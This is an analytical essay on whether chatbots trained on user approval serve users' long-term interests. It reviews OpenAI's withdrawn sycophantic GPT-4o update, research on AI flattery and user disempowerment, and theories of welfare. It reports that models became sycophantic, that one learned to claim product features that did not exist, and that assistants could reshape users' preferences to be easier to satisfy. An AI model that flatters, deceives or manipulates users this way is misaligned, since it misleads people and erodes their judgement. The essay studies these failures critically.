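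Suppose the woman opens a chatbot to ask about her pension. The useful part of the conversation takes ten minutes and is worth 3 units a minute to her, while anything else she might do is worth 1 unit a minute, so she gains 20 units. Now the developer makes each answer end with a tempting follow-up question, and she stays for another fifteen minutes that are worth nothing to her. Her session has more than doubled in length, but her gain has fallen to 5. If she stays for thirty extra minutes instead, she is 10 units worse off than if she had never opened the chatbot. At some point her considered self notices, and she stops using it. In the model too, engagement can climb steadily until users suddenly quit.

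Longer sessions can also be a good sign. If the developer doubled the useful part of the conversation instead, the woman would stay for twenty minutes and gain 40. Kleinberg and his co-authors show that whether more engagement makes users happier depends on which features of the content produced it, so a platform cannot tell from session length alone whether users are happier. Even a well-intentioned platform can get this wrong if it treats what people do as evidence of what they want.

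The model fits chatbots imperfectly because it describes media feeds, and a rater who compares two replies side by side is thinking harder than someone who keeps scrolling. A paid rater may even be more clear-headed about the woman's retirement than she is. But people can approve of a reply for the wrong reason even after reflecting on it. The woman also has plenty of time to think, and she may still prefer the congratulations.

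### The update that OpenAI withdrew

The clearest case of approval signals going wrong in a product is an OpenAI update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. OpenAI released the update on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later, after users complained that the model praised almost anything they told it. In two posts over the following days, OpenAI acknowledged that the model had also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

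OpenAI's explanation closely matches the mechanism above. The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the company believed that this and other changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. The update did well in OpenAI's usual tests, and users in a small trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the release process included no specific test for sycophancy, and OpenAI released the update. The company conceded that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

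This is unusually direct evidence, since a developer changed the approval signal and then reported what followed. It still falls short of an experiment, because OpenAI combined several changes, including some to how the model used memory and newer data, and did not publish a version with only the new ratings added. The withdrawal is also evidence against the most pessimistic view of commercial incentives, because public embarrassment led the company to act within days. But an update that made the model only slightly more flattering might have stayed in place. User pressure can also work against flattery. Anderson and colleagues observe that people complained when the model was too affirming, and again when it became cold.

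### What flattery does to the people who receive it

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) first measured how often 11 language models endorsed what a user had done or planned to do. On average, the models did so 49 per cent more often than human advisers. In one case, described by The Decoder, someone asked whether it had been all right to hang a bag of rubbish on a tree in a park without bins. The most popular human answer was that visitors are expected to take their rubbish home, whereas GPT-4o commended the person's intention to clean up.

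Cheng and colleagues tested models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they behaved badly. The forum had judged all of these posters to be in the wrong, but the models sided with them in 51 per cent of cases. Random guessing would give about the same result, so we can't tell from this figure alone whether the models were flattering the posters or judging poorly. The comparison on ordinary requests for advice is more informative, because human advisers endorsed the action 39 per cent of the time and the models could err in either direction. But the endorsement rate counts only replies that took an explicit side, which for the typical model left 885 of 3,027 requests. Cheng and colleagues report that other ways of counting give the same pattern.

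They then ran three preregistered experiments with 2,405 Americans. In the first two, participants imagined being the person the forum had blamed in one of four quarrels, and read a reply that either approved or disapproved of that person's behaviour. In the third, 800 people described a real conflict from their own lives and discussed it over eight turns with a version of GPT-4o. The model had instructions to treat the participant's actions as justified in half of the conversations and as unjustified in the other half. Afterwards everyone rated, on a seven-point scale, how far they had been in the right and how willing they were to apologise or otherwise mend things.

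| Effect of the approving replies, compared with the disapproving ones | Imagined quarrel, first study | Imagined quarrel, second study | Real conflict, live chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that one was in the right | +62% | +43% | +25% |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −28% | −21% | −10% |
| Rated quality of the reply, all three studies | +9 to 15% | +9 to 15% | +9 to 15% |

Participants also wrote to the other person in the quarrel. Three quarters of those who had received disapproving replies apologised or admitted fault, compared with half of those who had received approving ones. A warm, human-like tone made no difference to these effects. People trusted the same reply less when told that it came from an AI system rather than a human, but it influenced them just as much.

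The ratings matter most for training. People judged the approving replies to be better, trusted the model more and said they were 13 per cent more likely to use it again for similar questions. Many described the approving model as fair or objective, so they had not knowingly chosen flattery over advice. If the woman in the pension example makes the same mistake, the developer will take her thumbs-up as evidence that the congratulations were good advice.

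The live chat is limited as evidence of harm because it can't show how much of the gap comes from flattery and how much from criticism. It had no neutral group, because replies that the researchers meant as neutral often came across as approval. The researchers deliberately chose real conflicts in which it was unclear who was to blame, but the disapproving model condemned participants regardless. It was therefore not a candid adviser either, and some of the people it persuaded to apologise may have had nothing to apologise for. The experiment does show that a model's stance moves people's judgement and that they prefer the flattering stance. The "dependence" in the title is only what people said they would do when asked a few minutes after the chat.

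These rates also describe models that developers have since replaced. The study's preprint, Cheng, Lee and colleagues' *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), dates the tests to between March and August 2025, and the newest model it lists is GPT-5. In *When AI Gives Advice* (2025), experts ranked GPT-4o above GPT-5 on every measure except sycophancy, which suggests why progress might be uneven. If that is typical, developers who make a model less sycophantic have to accept worse marks on other qualities people notice, such as warmth. *Tailored to you* (2026), citing a benchmark by Cheng and others, still describes models' advice as more sycophantic than people's, but it would be a mistake to apply the 49 per cent figure to the models of autumn 2026.

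### Advice that people follow without feeling better

Flattery from chatbots matters more because people often act on what chatbots tell them. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial with a representative sample of 2,302 people in the United Kingdom. Of the participants who talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes about subjects such as their health, career or relationships, 75 per cent later reported following its advice. According to Popular Science's *Stop asking AI for life advice*, the researchers asked about this two weeks after the conversation, and the share was still 60 per cent for severe personal problems and high-stakes recommendations. The participants' well-being showed no lasting improvement.

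Finding no benefit two weeks later is not evidence that the advice did harm. One 20-minute conversation is a small influence on how a person feels by then compared with everything else in their life, and even excellent career advice might take a year to help. The figures for following advice are also self-reported. People do seem to use some judgement, since *Tailored to you* cites an experiment in which they seldom adopted moral advice that came with a bad justification. That judgement gives them some protection against poor reasoning, but less against a well-argued reply that agrees with what they already wanted to do.

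*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) reports a longer trial, in which people talked to AI systems over a month. Some of the systems behaved as though they wanted a relationship with the user. Compared with the others, these had no detectable effect on participants' emotional health (a difference of 0.00 standard deviations) or social health (0.04). People who discussed emotional problems ended the month with slightly worse emotional health than people who discussed politics, by 0.06 standard deviations. A trial with thousands of people can barely detect effects this small, and a developer would never see them in its ratings.

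There is also evidence that approval-trained models give good advice. *When AI Gives Advice* reports two studies, with 210 participants in all, in which experts compared models' replies with the most popular advice on Reddit. The experts ranked the models higher overall, and higher on effectiveness as well as warmth. A chatbot may well be an improvement for someone whose realistic alternative is an internet forum. But the experts, like the raters in training, judged the advice by reading it and did not find out what happened to anyone who took it.

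### Disempowerment in real conversations

Experiments cannot show how often such things happen in ordinary use. Sharma and colleagues looked for them in 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, from one week of December 2025, about 60 per cent of them using Claude Sonnet 4.5. The researchers call a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgements are not authentically hers, or her actions do not fit her values. People's real values are rarely clear from a transcript, so the researchers mostly measured the potential for disempowerment. To protect users' privacy, other Claude models read and classified the conversations, and more than 95 per cent of the classifications fell within one severity level of a human's.

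Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, reality distortion, such as a model confirming that a user was the target of a conspiracy, appeared in 0.076 per cent of conversations. At 100 million conversations a day, which the researchers consider a conservative figure for a large chatbot, that rate would mean about 76,000 cases daily. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1 per cent of those about software, which made up roughly 40 per cent of the total.

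Reality distortion occurred mainly when the model sycophantically validated beliefs that users already held. The model did not often invent falsehoods outright. In other conversations, users asked the model to write complete messages to a partner or relative and appeared to send them unchanged. Some later said that they regretted it and that the message "wasn't me".

The researchers also examined a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential received a higher share of thumbs-up than average, for all three kinds. Where there were signs that the harm had actually occurred, ratings depended on the type of harm. They were still above average when users had adopted a false belief and acted on it, but well below average when users had acted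 or judged in a way that did not fit their values, probably because many of these cases were detectable only through expressions of regret. A rating can reflect a harm only if the user has noticed it by the time she rates the conversation.

The pattern in the ratings is a correlation. People rated whole conversations, and nobody knows how they would have rated less validating replies. People who rate conversations may also differ from those who don't. The researchers saw disempowerment potential increase over the period, most sharply around June 2025, but could not tell whether the cause was new models, new users or more openness among existing users.

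They also tested the middle step of the mechanism, the reward model. They wrote 360 artificial prompts that invited disempowering answers, such as requests to be told what to do, and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 32 replies to each. They then picked the reply that scored highest on a reward model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. Picking the best of a larger number of replies imitates training harder on the reward. If the reward model had favoured disempowerment, the share of disempowering replies should have risen as that number grew, but it stayed roughly level.

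This is the best evidence against a simple version of the argument. Thumbs-up ratings favour disempowering conversations, but using a reward model trained with other goals in mind did not make replies more disempowering, at least on these prompts. It didn't make them less disempowering either, so a model that began with a habit of telling people what to do would have kept it after training. The grader sometimes classified two replies with identical advice differently because one added that the user knew best, and this noise could hide a small effect.

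The study counts a conversation as risky when a user hands her moral judgements to the model, and users also rated these conversations above average. Approval can therefore reward a model for deciding for users as well as for agreeing with them. Sharma and colleagues think people may simply have a robust desire to defer. On their account, a trustee that replaced the woman's judgement with its own, however kindly, would be part of the problem. They want models to help people work out for themselves what they value.

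### How much of the harm comes from training

Denton and colleagues call these concerns "alignment myopia", meaning a focus on what users prefer in the moment with too little attention to what follows. They argue from the premise that developers train models as if immediate preference were a reliable guide to what will benefit users over time. For evidence, they review research on how using language models relates to four parts of well-being: thinking and learning, relationships, emotions, and people's sense of identity and agency.

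The review reports benefits in each area. AI systems reduce mental effort at work, and older tutoring programs improved learning. Practising a difficult conversation with a chatbot can make people more confident in the real one. Anxious or lonely people can find relief in talking to a program that doesn't judge them. AI companions can also improve well-being over a longer period for people who already have a moderate circle of friends. Denton and colleagues want developers to keep these benefits, but object that ratings reflect them without reflecting the later harms.

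As one example of harm, Denton and colleagues cite a year-long study of cancer specialists who worked faster at first but gradually lost expertise. Students who rely on AI without careful guidance may learn less while feeling more competent. Some users come to depend on a companion that is always available and never angry, and then find other people more difficult to deal with. The evidence for these claims is uneven. Several concern effects on whole societies, such as weaker norms of give and take. No one has measured some of these effects, for which Denton and colleagues cite researchers' warnings.

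They concede that the behaviour that training encourages is not the only cause of these harms, but say it can enable or worsen them. The paper mentions this only briefly, but it is important. Skills fade without practice, so the cancer specialists would probably have lost some of theirs even with an accurate tool that never flattered anyone. A chatbot that did exactly what students asked, as a good delegate would, could leave them just as ignorant. None of the studies in this debate has compared two otherwise identical models, one trained on immediate approval and the other on later outcomes, and followed their users for long enough to see a difference. The argument is strongest for sycophancy, because OpenAI's experience links it to training on approval, and Cheng and colleagues link it to what people believe and intend. The argument is weaker for dependence and loss of skill, which may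 have more to do with how often people use a model than with how the developer trained it.

Replacing the approval signal would also require deciding what to use instead. Denton and colleagues warn against substituting a single fixed idea of long-term welfare for people's current preferences, since standards of well-being differ between people and cultures. The woman who wants to stop work at sixty might have heard and believed the warning about her rent, and still decided that stopping was worth seven years of having little money. A reward that penalized that choice would have its own errors, and she might have no way to report them.

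## What long-term interests are and how a model could estimate them

A model that acts as a trustee needs some account of what is good for the user. Suppose a man who has worked in a council's payroll office for eleven years asks a chatbot to write his resignation letter because he wants to make furniture for a living. He has enough savings to live on for eight months. He doesn't know that if he stays another five months, the council will pay him a long-service award worth half a year's salary. A delegate would write the letter, but what a trustee should do depends on an unsettled philosophical dispute about welfare.

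### What might count as good for him

*Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) lists six possible targets for an AI system: a person's instructions, expressed intentions, revealed preferences, informed preferences, interests, and values. The first three are all based on what the man wants now, but they can conflict. His instruction is to write a letter. His intention is presumably a letter that leaves him on good terms with his manager. His behaviour might reveal a preference to stay, since he has turned up for eleven years.

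The man could have stayed those eleven years because he likes payroll, because he fears poverty, or because he never got round to leaving. Gabriel points out that many different goals can make the same behaviour the best choice, so anyone inferring goals from behaviour has to assume something about how rational people are. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual assumption, Boltzmann rationality, which makes the probability of a choice proportional to exp(β × expected utility), where β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. With two options and β = 1, this is the Bradley-Terry formula. Boltzmann rationality treats mistakes as random, so a system that relied on it would infer that the man was satisfied with his job even if fear kept him there every year.

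Informed preferences are what he would want if he were rational and knew the facts. He would probably still want to leave, but in March. Many people find this target attractive because it corrects mistakes like the one about the award. Gabriel, drawing on David Hume, objects that well-informed people who reason perfectly can still want anything, including things that harm them. Some philosophers add that a rational person must also choose worthwhile ends, and would not spend his life counting blades of grass, but they disagree about which ends are worthwhile.

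Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal, coherent extrapolated volition, applies the same idea to humanity as a whole. Under it, an AI system should do what people would want if they knew more and had thought further. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object that it is far from clear how to put such a principle into practice. For the payroll clerk, this gets harder the further his wishes are extrapolated. Working out what he would want if he knew about the award takes one step. But he might have to live as a furniture maker for several years to know what he would want if he understood that life, and by then he would be a different person with different wishes.

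Hedonism is the theory that only pleasure and suffering matter for welfare, so his wishes matter only where they affect how he feels. If he would be happier with regular hours, familiar colleagues and a lathe in the garage than with customers who pay late, then on this view he should stay, even if he knows all this and still wants to go. An advantage of hedonism is that it counts a person's suffering even when he has resigned himself to it. But it also implies that a harmless drug that made him contented at his desk would be as good for him as work he had chosen, and many people will not accept that.

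Objective-list theories hold that some things are good for people whether or not they want them. Gabriel's examples include health, security, education, autonomy, relationships and a sense of self-worth. He considers disagreement about such lists relatively narrow. The lists also help with adaptive preferences, which form when people who have had few opportunities learn to want little. For example, a man whose parents taught him that nobody enjoys work may ask for less than he could have. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) cites such adaptation as one reason revealed preferences are not enough for alignment.

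Two trustees could agree on a list of interests and still give the payroll clerk opposite advice, because they weigh the items differently. If he leaves his job, he loses security and gains autonomy, and perhaps self-worth. Gabriel prefers to align AI with moral principles that leave people free to direct it within limits, rather than with interests alone. One reason is that what is good for the clerk doesn't determine what he owes to others, such as a child who depends on his wage.

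### Whether people have true preferences to recover

Identifying someone's informed preferences requires separating what they really want from their mistakes. Behavioural economists often try to do this by asking what the person would choose with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive ability and complete self-control. In *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) argue that this method models a person as a perfectly rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell, and that economists who use it never explain the inner agent's psychology.

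In one of their examples, workers chose a free snack for delivery a week later. Those who chose in the late afternoon, when most people are hungrier, were more likely to pick something unhealthy, even for the same delivery time. In another, students asked to choose between a coffee mug and money valued the mug at a median of $3.12, while students who already had the mug and could sell it valued it at $7.12. The choices in both cases are inconsistent, but we can't tell from them whether the healthy or the unhealthy snack is the true preference, or which price is the mistake. Similarly, on Sunday nights the clerk may dread work and want to resign, then feel content by Wednesday lunchtime, once back in the routine. The clerk may have no third preference that is independent of both the dread and the routine.

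Infante and colleagues accept that some choices can be corrected, such as when a customer pays more than necessary for energy although suppliers sell an identical product at different prices. The clerk's long-service award is nearly as simple a case, and a trustee can tell him about it without a theory of his inner self, but whether he should leave at all is more like the choice of snack.

The strongest reply is that purified preferences don't require an inner agent. *The econ within or the econ above* distinguishes procedural rationality, which concerns how a person reasons, from structural rationality, which concerns whether his attitudes are consistent. On the structural view, a person's purified preferences are those he would have if his attitudes were consistent. Suppose the clerk says that he cares most about evenings with his children, believes that a workshop would take up those evenings,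 and still intends to open one. We can say that he is making a mistake by his own standards without imagining a perfect reasoner inside him.

The reply succeeds against the charge that purification depends on bad psychology. However, there is often more than one way to make a person's preferences consistent. In another of Infante and colleagues' cases, many people prefer a certain $500,000 to a gamble with a 10 per cent chance of $2,500,000, an 89 per cent chance of $500,000 and a 1 per cent chance of nothing. Many of the same people prefer a 10 per cent chance of $2,500,000 to an 11 per cent chance of $500,000. These choices are inconsistent under standard decision theory, because the second problem only takes away an 89 per cent chance of $500,000 from both of the original options. A person can restore consistency by changing either choice, and the theory doesn't determine which. The clerk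 could likewise give up the workshop or give up some evenings. A trustee can point out the conflict, but resolving it for him would mean choosing his preference rather than discovering it.

Infante and colleagues directed their argument mainly at behavioural economists. In *On the Econ within*, part of a later exchange with the philosopher Daniel Hausman, Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) acknowledge that Hausman doesn't fully endorse the economists' approach, although he defends purification as a way to measure welfare.

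Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object more broadly that a system shouldn't start from preferences, because people construct them from values and reasons. The clerk wants a workshop because he cares about making things and is tired of taking orders, and he might satisfy both concerns in a way he hasn't thought of. A single score also assumes that he could trade security against craftsmanship at some fixed rate. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept such a score for limited tasks, such as buying groceries or planning a trip, but they think some large choices involve options that people can't rank. People also change what they value through drift, effort or a new way of life, and their later preferences need not be better informed than the earlier ones.

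They would therefore align a general assistant with the ideal of a good assistant rather than with its user's preferences. Such an assistant doesn't assume it knows what the clerk values. It helps him make an informed choice and, when the options are hard to compare, doesn't pretend to know which is better. It may put his values ahead of his immediate request, but it doesn't manipulate those values, and it considers other people. This is good guidance for a conversation, but it helps less when a model must act without one. A model casting someone's vote has to vote yes, vote no or abstain, and can't leave the decision to a person it hasn't consulted.

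### Asking a model to score future welfare

The easiest way to estimate long-term interests is to give a language model a description of the person and the options, and ask it to score how well off the person would be in one year and in ten. The trustee in Fulay and colleagues' experiment uses a similar method, with a formula for discounting later benefits.

The score depends on a theory of welfare but doesn't show which one. If the prompt doesn't say whether to count pleasure, informed wishes or a list of goods, the model will use whatever mixture it absorbed in training, and the developer may never learn what that was. The scores are also hard to check, because the clerk can follow only one path and the outcome won't be known for ten years. Park and colleagues' digital twins give some reason for caution, since they did well on survey answers but poorly on choices involving real money.

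A score also looks more precise than it is. If the model scores leaving at 6.1 out of 10 and staying at 5.8, rewording the description of the man might reverse the order. A developer can test for this by asking several times in different words. Consistent answers can still be wrong, because the model might overrate self-employment every time.

### Collecting ratings in hindsight

A different approach lets people judge advice after seeing its consequences. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a version called reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation. Before an evaluator rates a conversation, a second model simulates what the user would do next and how it would turn out.

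Their argument compares two ways of calculating the value of a conversation. Let s be a possible state of the world, z the user's state of mind after the conversation, and U(s, z) the utility she can expect in that state, given how she will act. Someone who rates the conversation straight away relies on the user's beliefs, b(s | z), and someone who rates it in hindsight relies on the simulator's probabilities, P(s):

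foresight value = sum over s of b(s | z) × U(s, z)

hindsight value = sum over s of P(s) × U(s, z)

A chatbot can raise the foresight value by making the user too optimistic. Suppose a customer needs a television with 8K resolution and none of the three in the shop has it. On Liang and colleagues' scale, buying the cheapest suitable set scores 1, buying an unsuitable one −1 and buying nothing 0. If the chatbot claims that one set is 8K and she is 90 per cent sure it is right, she expects a score of 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 from buying it, but she actually gets −1. If the chatbot had been honest, she would have bought nothing and scored 0. Customers would therefore rate the false claim above the honest answer at the till, but below it once they had used the television at home.

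The experiments covered shopping, restaurant recommendations and advice on courses. Liang and colleagues trained two small open models, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, and used the larger Llama-3.1-70B to simulate both the customer and the outcomes. They collected 11,000 comparisons for each task. Only the assistant could see a table of each product's features. In the main shopping experiment, training on immediate ratings raised satisfaction but pushed true utility below zero, as the model learned to claim features that the products lacked. Training on hindsight ratings raised both satisfaction and true utility.

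They then gave 200 people requirements to meet in made-up shopping scenarios and assigned each person to one of two versions of the same model. Everyone rated the service twice, first right after deciding. Before the second rating, buyers learned whether their purchase met the requirement, while those who had bought nothing received no new information.

| Result with human shoppers | Model trained on immediate ratings | Model trained on hindsight ratings |
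|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction straight after the decision (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction once the outcome was known (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

The first row matters most because it shows that people could hardly distinguish the two models until they learned the outcome. Training on hindsight also helped a little outside shopping. On a sycophancy benchmark where lower is better, the model trained on hindsight scored 0.667, compared with 0.685 for the untrained model and 0.700 for the one trained on immediate ratings.

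However, these results cover only outcomes that appear within minutes, not the years over which long-term interests play out. The researchers told participants what they needed and could check a table to see whether they had got it, but no such table exists for careers. Liang and colleagues note that a simple simulation may not capture choices with many stages and complicated causes. They also argue that an inaccurate simulator gives the assistant no reason to deceive, as long as the simulator's predictions don't depend on what the assistant said. That seems right, but an inaccurate simulator can still do harm. If it underestimates how often small workshops fail, an assistant trained on its predictions will encourage the clerk too much, without any deceit.

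### Measuring regret and progress

Developers could also wait for outcomes instead of simulating them. In arguing for an optional well-being mode, Anderson and colleagues propose asking willing users, days or weeks later, about regret, clarity and progress towards their goals. Researchers could add established questionnaires, such as the Satisfaction with Life Scale and the PERMA Profiler, which measures several aspects of flourishing. Developers would first use the answers to evaluate models and, after validating the answers, use them for training.

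Anderson and colleagues describe three kinds of training signal that require different amounts of resources. The least demanding scores each reply for features that psychologists connect with well-being, such as inviting the user to take another person's perspective, or offering support without endorsing a doubtful plan. Researchers would first have to check that these features predict later outcomes. The most demanding compares whole conversations by their outcomes and rates those that ended in less regret higher.

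Between these, a developer can train a model to predict a conversation's eventual outcome from its early turns, then reward each reply by how much it raises or lowers that prediction. Suppose the predicted chance that the clerk will be glad of his decision starts at 0.5, rises to 0.6 after one reply and falls to 0.4 after the next. Those replies get +0.1 and −0.2. If he later reports that he is glad, which counts as 1, the last reply gets the remaining 0.6. The total is 0.5, the outcome minus the starting prediction, regardless of the predictions in between. The method therefore gives the model earlier feedback on which replies helped, without changing which conversation counts as best. As Anderson and colleagues stress, it can't determine what the outcome should be.

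Follow-up surveys can mislead if people with regrets are less likely to answer. Imagine that 100 people resign after similar conversations and 40 regret it. If half of the contented people answer but only a quarter of those with regrets do, the developer receives 30 contented replies and 10 regretful ones, and calculates a regret rate of 25 per cent instead of 40. People also adapt, so a man whose business failed may report much the same satisfaction two years later as one whose business survived. Infante and colleagues cite evidence that people's judgements of their whole lives depend on what they are attending to at the time, so a survey that opens with a question about resigning will make the resignation seem more important than it is.

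Even if he reports his regret honestly, he knows only how the choice he made turned out. If he stays, he may regret it for years without knowing that his workshop would have closed in the first winter. Anderson and colleagues concede that follow-up data are noisy and sensitive, and want developers to collect as little as possible, with consent. They propose a research agenda, and nobody has yet shown that training on such reports improves users' lives.

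### Asking people for their own long-term goals

A developer could avoid much of this by asking users what their aims are. The clerk might write that he wants to own his home by 55, see more of his children and do work he is proud of. The model would compare his later requests with these aims and mention any conflict. This method is closer to a delegate's than any of the others, because the clerk sets the aims and the model uses its own judgement only about how to achieve them.

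The clerk may not write down what he cares about. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024) distinguishes values from goals and preferences. It defines values as criteria for choosing that don't serve some further purpose. Goals are often strategies for pursuing a value, and preferences depend on how a person currently understands the options. Owning a home, for example, may be the clerk's strategy for feeling secure. A model that protected this goal could advise him against renting somewhere cheaper, even if renting would make him more secure. A short conversation about why he wants each thing would catch some of these errors. It would not catch adaptive preferences, because a man who has learned to expect little will set modest goals.

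Goals also go out of date. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes Alice, who has health problems and asks her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to forget the rule and order her some fast food. Both requests are sincere, and another statement from Alice couldn't settle which one to follow, because it would raise the same question of which version of Alice has authority.

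### When advice changes what people will later endorse

Each of these methods can also fail because a model may change the person whose judgement it relies on. Carroll and colleagues extend Alice's story to a case where her assistant learns to maximise her future satisfaction. Soothing her worries about health works better than urging her to eat well, so the assistant does that, and she ends up satisfied with both her diet and the assistant. Alice would have been horrified by this outcome when she first asked for help. Hindsight feedback doesn't prevent it, because that method assumes that the user's underlying preferences stay fixed. It does stop a model from benefiting from false beliefs about outcomes, but Alice knows exactly what she is eating.

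Carroll and colleagues analyse such cases with a mathematical model in which the AI system's actions can change the person's reward function, which determines how good each event is for her. In one example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories. He initially rates seeing them at −100, but seeing them changes him so that he rates it at +100. If the system adds up Bob's ratings at each moment, showing him the theories scores −100 in the first round and +100 in every later one, so it is the best policy over more than two rounds.

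This is awkward for trustees because they look far ahead. The losses from changing someone come early and the gains accumulate, so a longer horizon can make changing them more worthwhile. Carroll and colleagues prove a version of this for systems that add up satisfaction over time, whenever the changed person would be easier to satisfy on average. A short horizon isn't safe either, because a system that considers only immediate results will rate clickbait highly and miss the trust it destroys.

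They compare eight rules for deciding which version of the person should judge what happens.

| Whose judgement counts | How the rule can fail |
|---|---|
| The person at each moment | Rewards turning him into someone easier to please |
| The person at the end | Ignores every earlier objection |
| The person at the start | Can lock in early views or make his later self miserable |
| The person as he would have become without AI | Gives up improvements on that natural course and may still allow bad influence |
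| The person at each moment, with no change to his natural course allowed | May leave the system almost nothing to do |
| The person now, with no regard for the future | Still allows clickbait and makes the system less capable |
| One version chosen as correct | Someone has to choose it, and pursuing its wishes can still change him |
| Every version he could become, none of them worse off than without AI | Often permits only inaction |

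Carroll and colleagues place Yudkowsky's proposal under the rule that picks one correct version. They illustrate a problem with that rule using Derek, a character they adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if poetry won't make him happy. His assistant could motivate him to become one, but once he lives as a poet he will hate it. Similarly, if an assistant serves the preferences the furniture maker had when he wrote on Sunday, he may become someone who wishes it hadn't.

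Carroll and colleagues use deliberately simple examples and assume that the system already knows how each version of a person would judge every outcome. Real systems would know less, which makes the problem harder. They prove that failures are possible but don't estimate how common they are. Still, people manage to help friends whose wishes change, even without a theory of which wishes count, and Carroll and colleagues take some hope from that.

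The rule in the last row of the table is the closest to one a cautious trustee could use. Under this rule, a policy π passes if EU(π) ≥ EU(doing nothing) for every reward function the person could come to have, where EU is expected utility. Urging the clerk to resign would fail if he might later wish he had stayed, and urging him to stay could fail for the opposite reason. Even telling him about the long-service award could fail, although he can take the money and then leave. The award may keep him in the office until March, and by then he may no longer want to go. Judged by what he wanted on Sunday, when he asked for the letter, that could be a loss.

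## An experiment that compared the two roles on policy votes

A delegate and a trustee are easier to compare on a yes-or-no vote than on a career decision, because both have to choose one of two answers and a researcher can count how often they differ. Fulay and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology released such a comparison in October 2025 and published the final version in March 2026 in the proceedings of EACL, a European conference on computational linguistics.

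The experiment tested whether a trustee would side with experts more often than a delegate on policies where experts agree, and whether it would lean towards the model's own positions where experts disagree. It also examined which voters' results changed most between the two roles, and whether larger models showed bigger differences than smaller ones.

### Invented voters and thirty statements

The experiment used 100 fictional voters and no human participants. GPT-4o generated 100 sets of demographic facts intended to cover a diverse range of Americans, then wrote a detailed biography for each voter. One biography describes Carlos Ramirez, a 29-year-old manager at a technology firm in San Diego. He left community college without a degree, is a registered Democrat, volunteers at his church and lives with his younger brother. The voters include 39 Democrats, 36 Republicans and 25 Independents.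 Thirty-six have incomes under $50,000, and 22 have incomes over $100,000.

To find contested issues, Fulay and colleagues took topics from the Comparative Agendas Project, which classifies public policy by subject. For each topic, they searched a collection of proposals from an earlier study of AI-assisted deliberation and picked one that voters could answer with a clear yes or no and that experts had not settled. The text mentions fifteen topics, but the tables list ten contested issues: the minimum wage, abortion, race and gender in hiring and admissions, universal healthcare, sex education, eating less meat, immigration, prison sentences, a government pension for everyone over 65, and housing for homeless people.

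The five issues with an expert consensus are restricting carbon emissions, allowing genetically modified food, requiring vaccination for public schools, keeping tariffs low and keeping fluoride in drinking water. The researchers cite scientific reviews or surveys of experts for each, and stress that a consensus can change and doesn't guarantee that a policy is right.

Each statement has a reversed version, so there are thirty in all. For instance, one statement would make sex education mandatory in schools, and its counterpart would make it optional or leave it to parents. A model with a bias toward voting yes will support both. Some pairs are not exact opposites. One statement is that sentences for violent crime should be longer, and its counterpart is that they are already sufficient and should probably be reduced. A voter who wanted to keep sentences as they are could reasonably reject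 both.

### How the models voted

The researchers tested GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o mini, along with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet and the smaller Claude Haiku. To make the answers easier to reproduce, they ran every model at temperature zero, which makes a model always pick the most likely next piece of text.

They first recorded each model's default stance by asking it, without a biography, whether it would support the policy and whether the policy would benefit society as a whole. The trustee prompts asked about the benefit to one person instead, so the default stance and a trustee's vote differ by more than the biography.

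To test the delegate role, the researchers gave the model a person's biography and asked for a reason and a yes-or-no answer. They used five prompts because small changes in wording can alter a model's answers. In four, they asked in different ways how the person would vote, or how the model would vote as the person's proxy. In the fifth, they explained the delegate's role from political theory and asked how such a representative would vote.

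For the trustee, the researchers asked the model to score from 0 to 100 how well the person would fare under a yes and under a no, and a formula then turned the scores into a vote. They used six of these prompts, three for each of two formulas. Several listed things to consider, such as money, relationships and work. If every model answered every prompt about every voter and statement, the experiment produced 132,000 answers. The researchers put its cost at about $500.

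The first formula is exponential discounting, which the economist Paul Samuelson proposed in 1937. The model scores six consecutive five-year periods, u₀ to u₅, which together cover thirty years. For each option, the total is:

U(α) = u₀ + αu₁ + α²u₂ + α³u₃ + α⁴u₄ + α⁵u₅

The trustee votes yes if the total for yes is higher and otherwise votes no. The researchers vary α between 0 and 1. At α = 1, all thirty years count equally. At α = 0.5, the first five years carry about half of the total weight and the last five less than 2 per cent. At α = 0, only the first five years count.

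For example, suppose a model scores the options for the 58-year-old woman deciding on the state pension. It gives a no vote 50 in every period. It gives a yes vote 40 and 45 in the first two periods, when she mostly pays the tax, and 65 in each of the other four, when she draws the pension. At α = 1, yes wins by 345 to 300, but at α = 0.5, no wins by about 98 to 93. The vote changes from no to yes as α rises past roughly 0.62.

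The second formula draws on a theory that treats a person as having a short-term self and a long-term self. The model gives only two scores for each option, and the total is a weighted sum:

U(α) = α × u(short) + (1 − α) × u(long)

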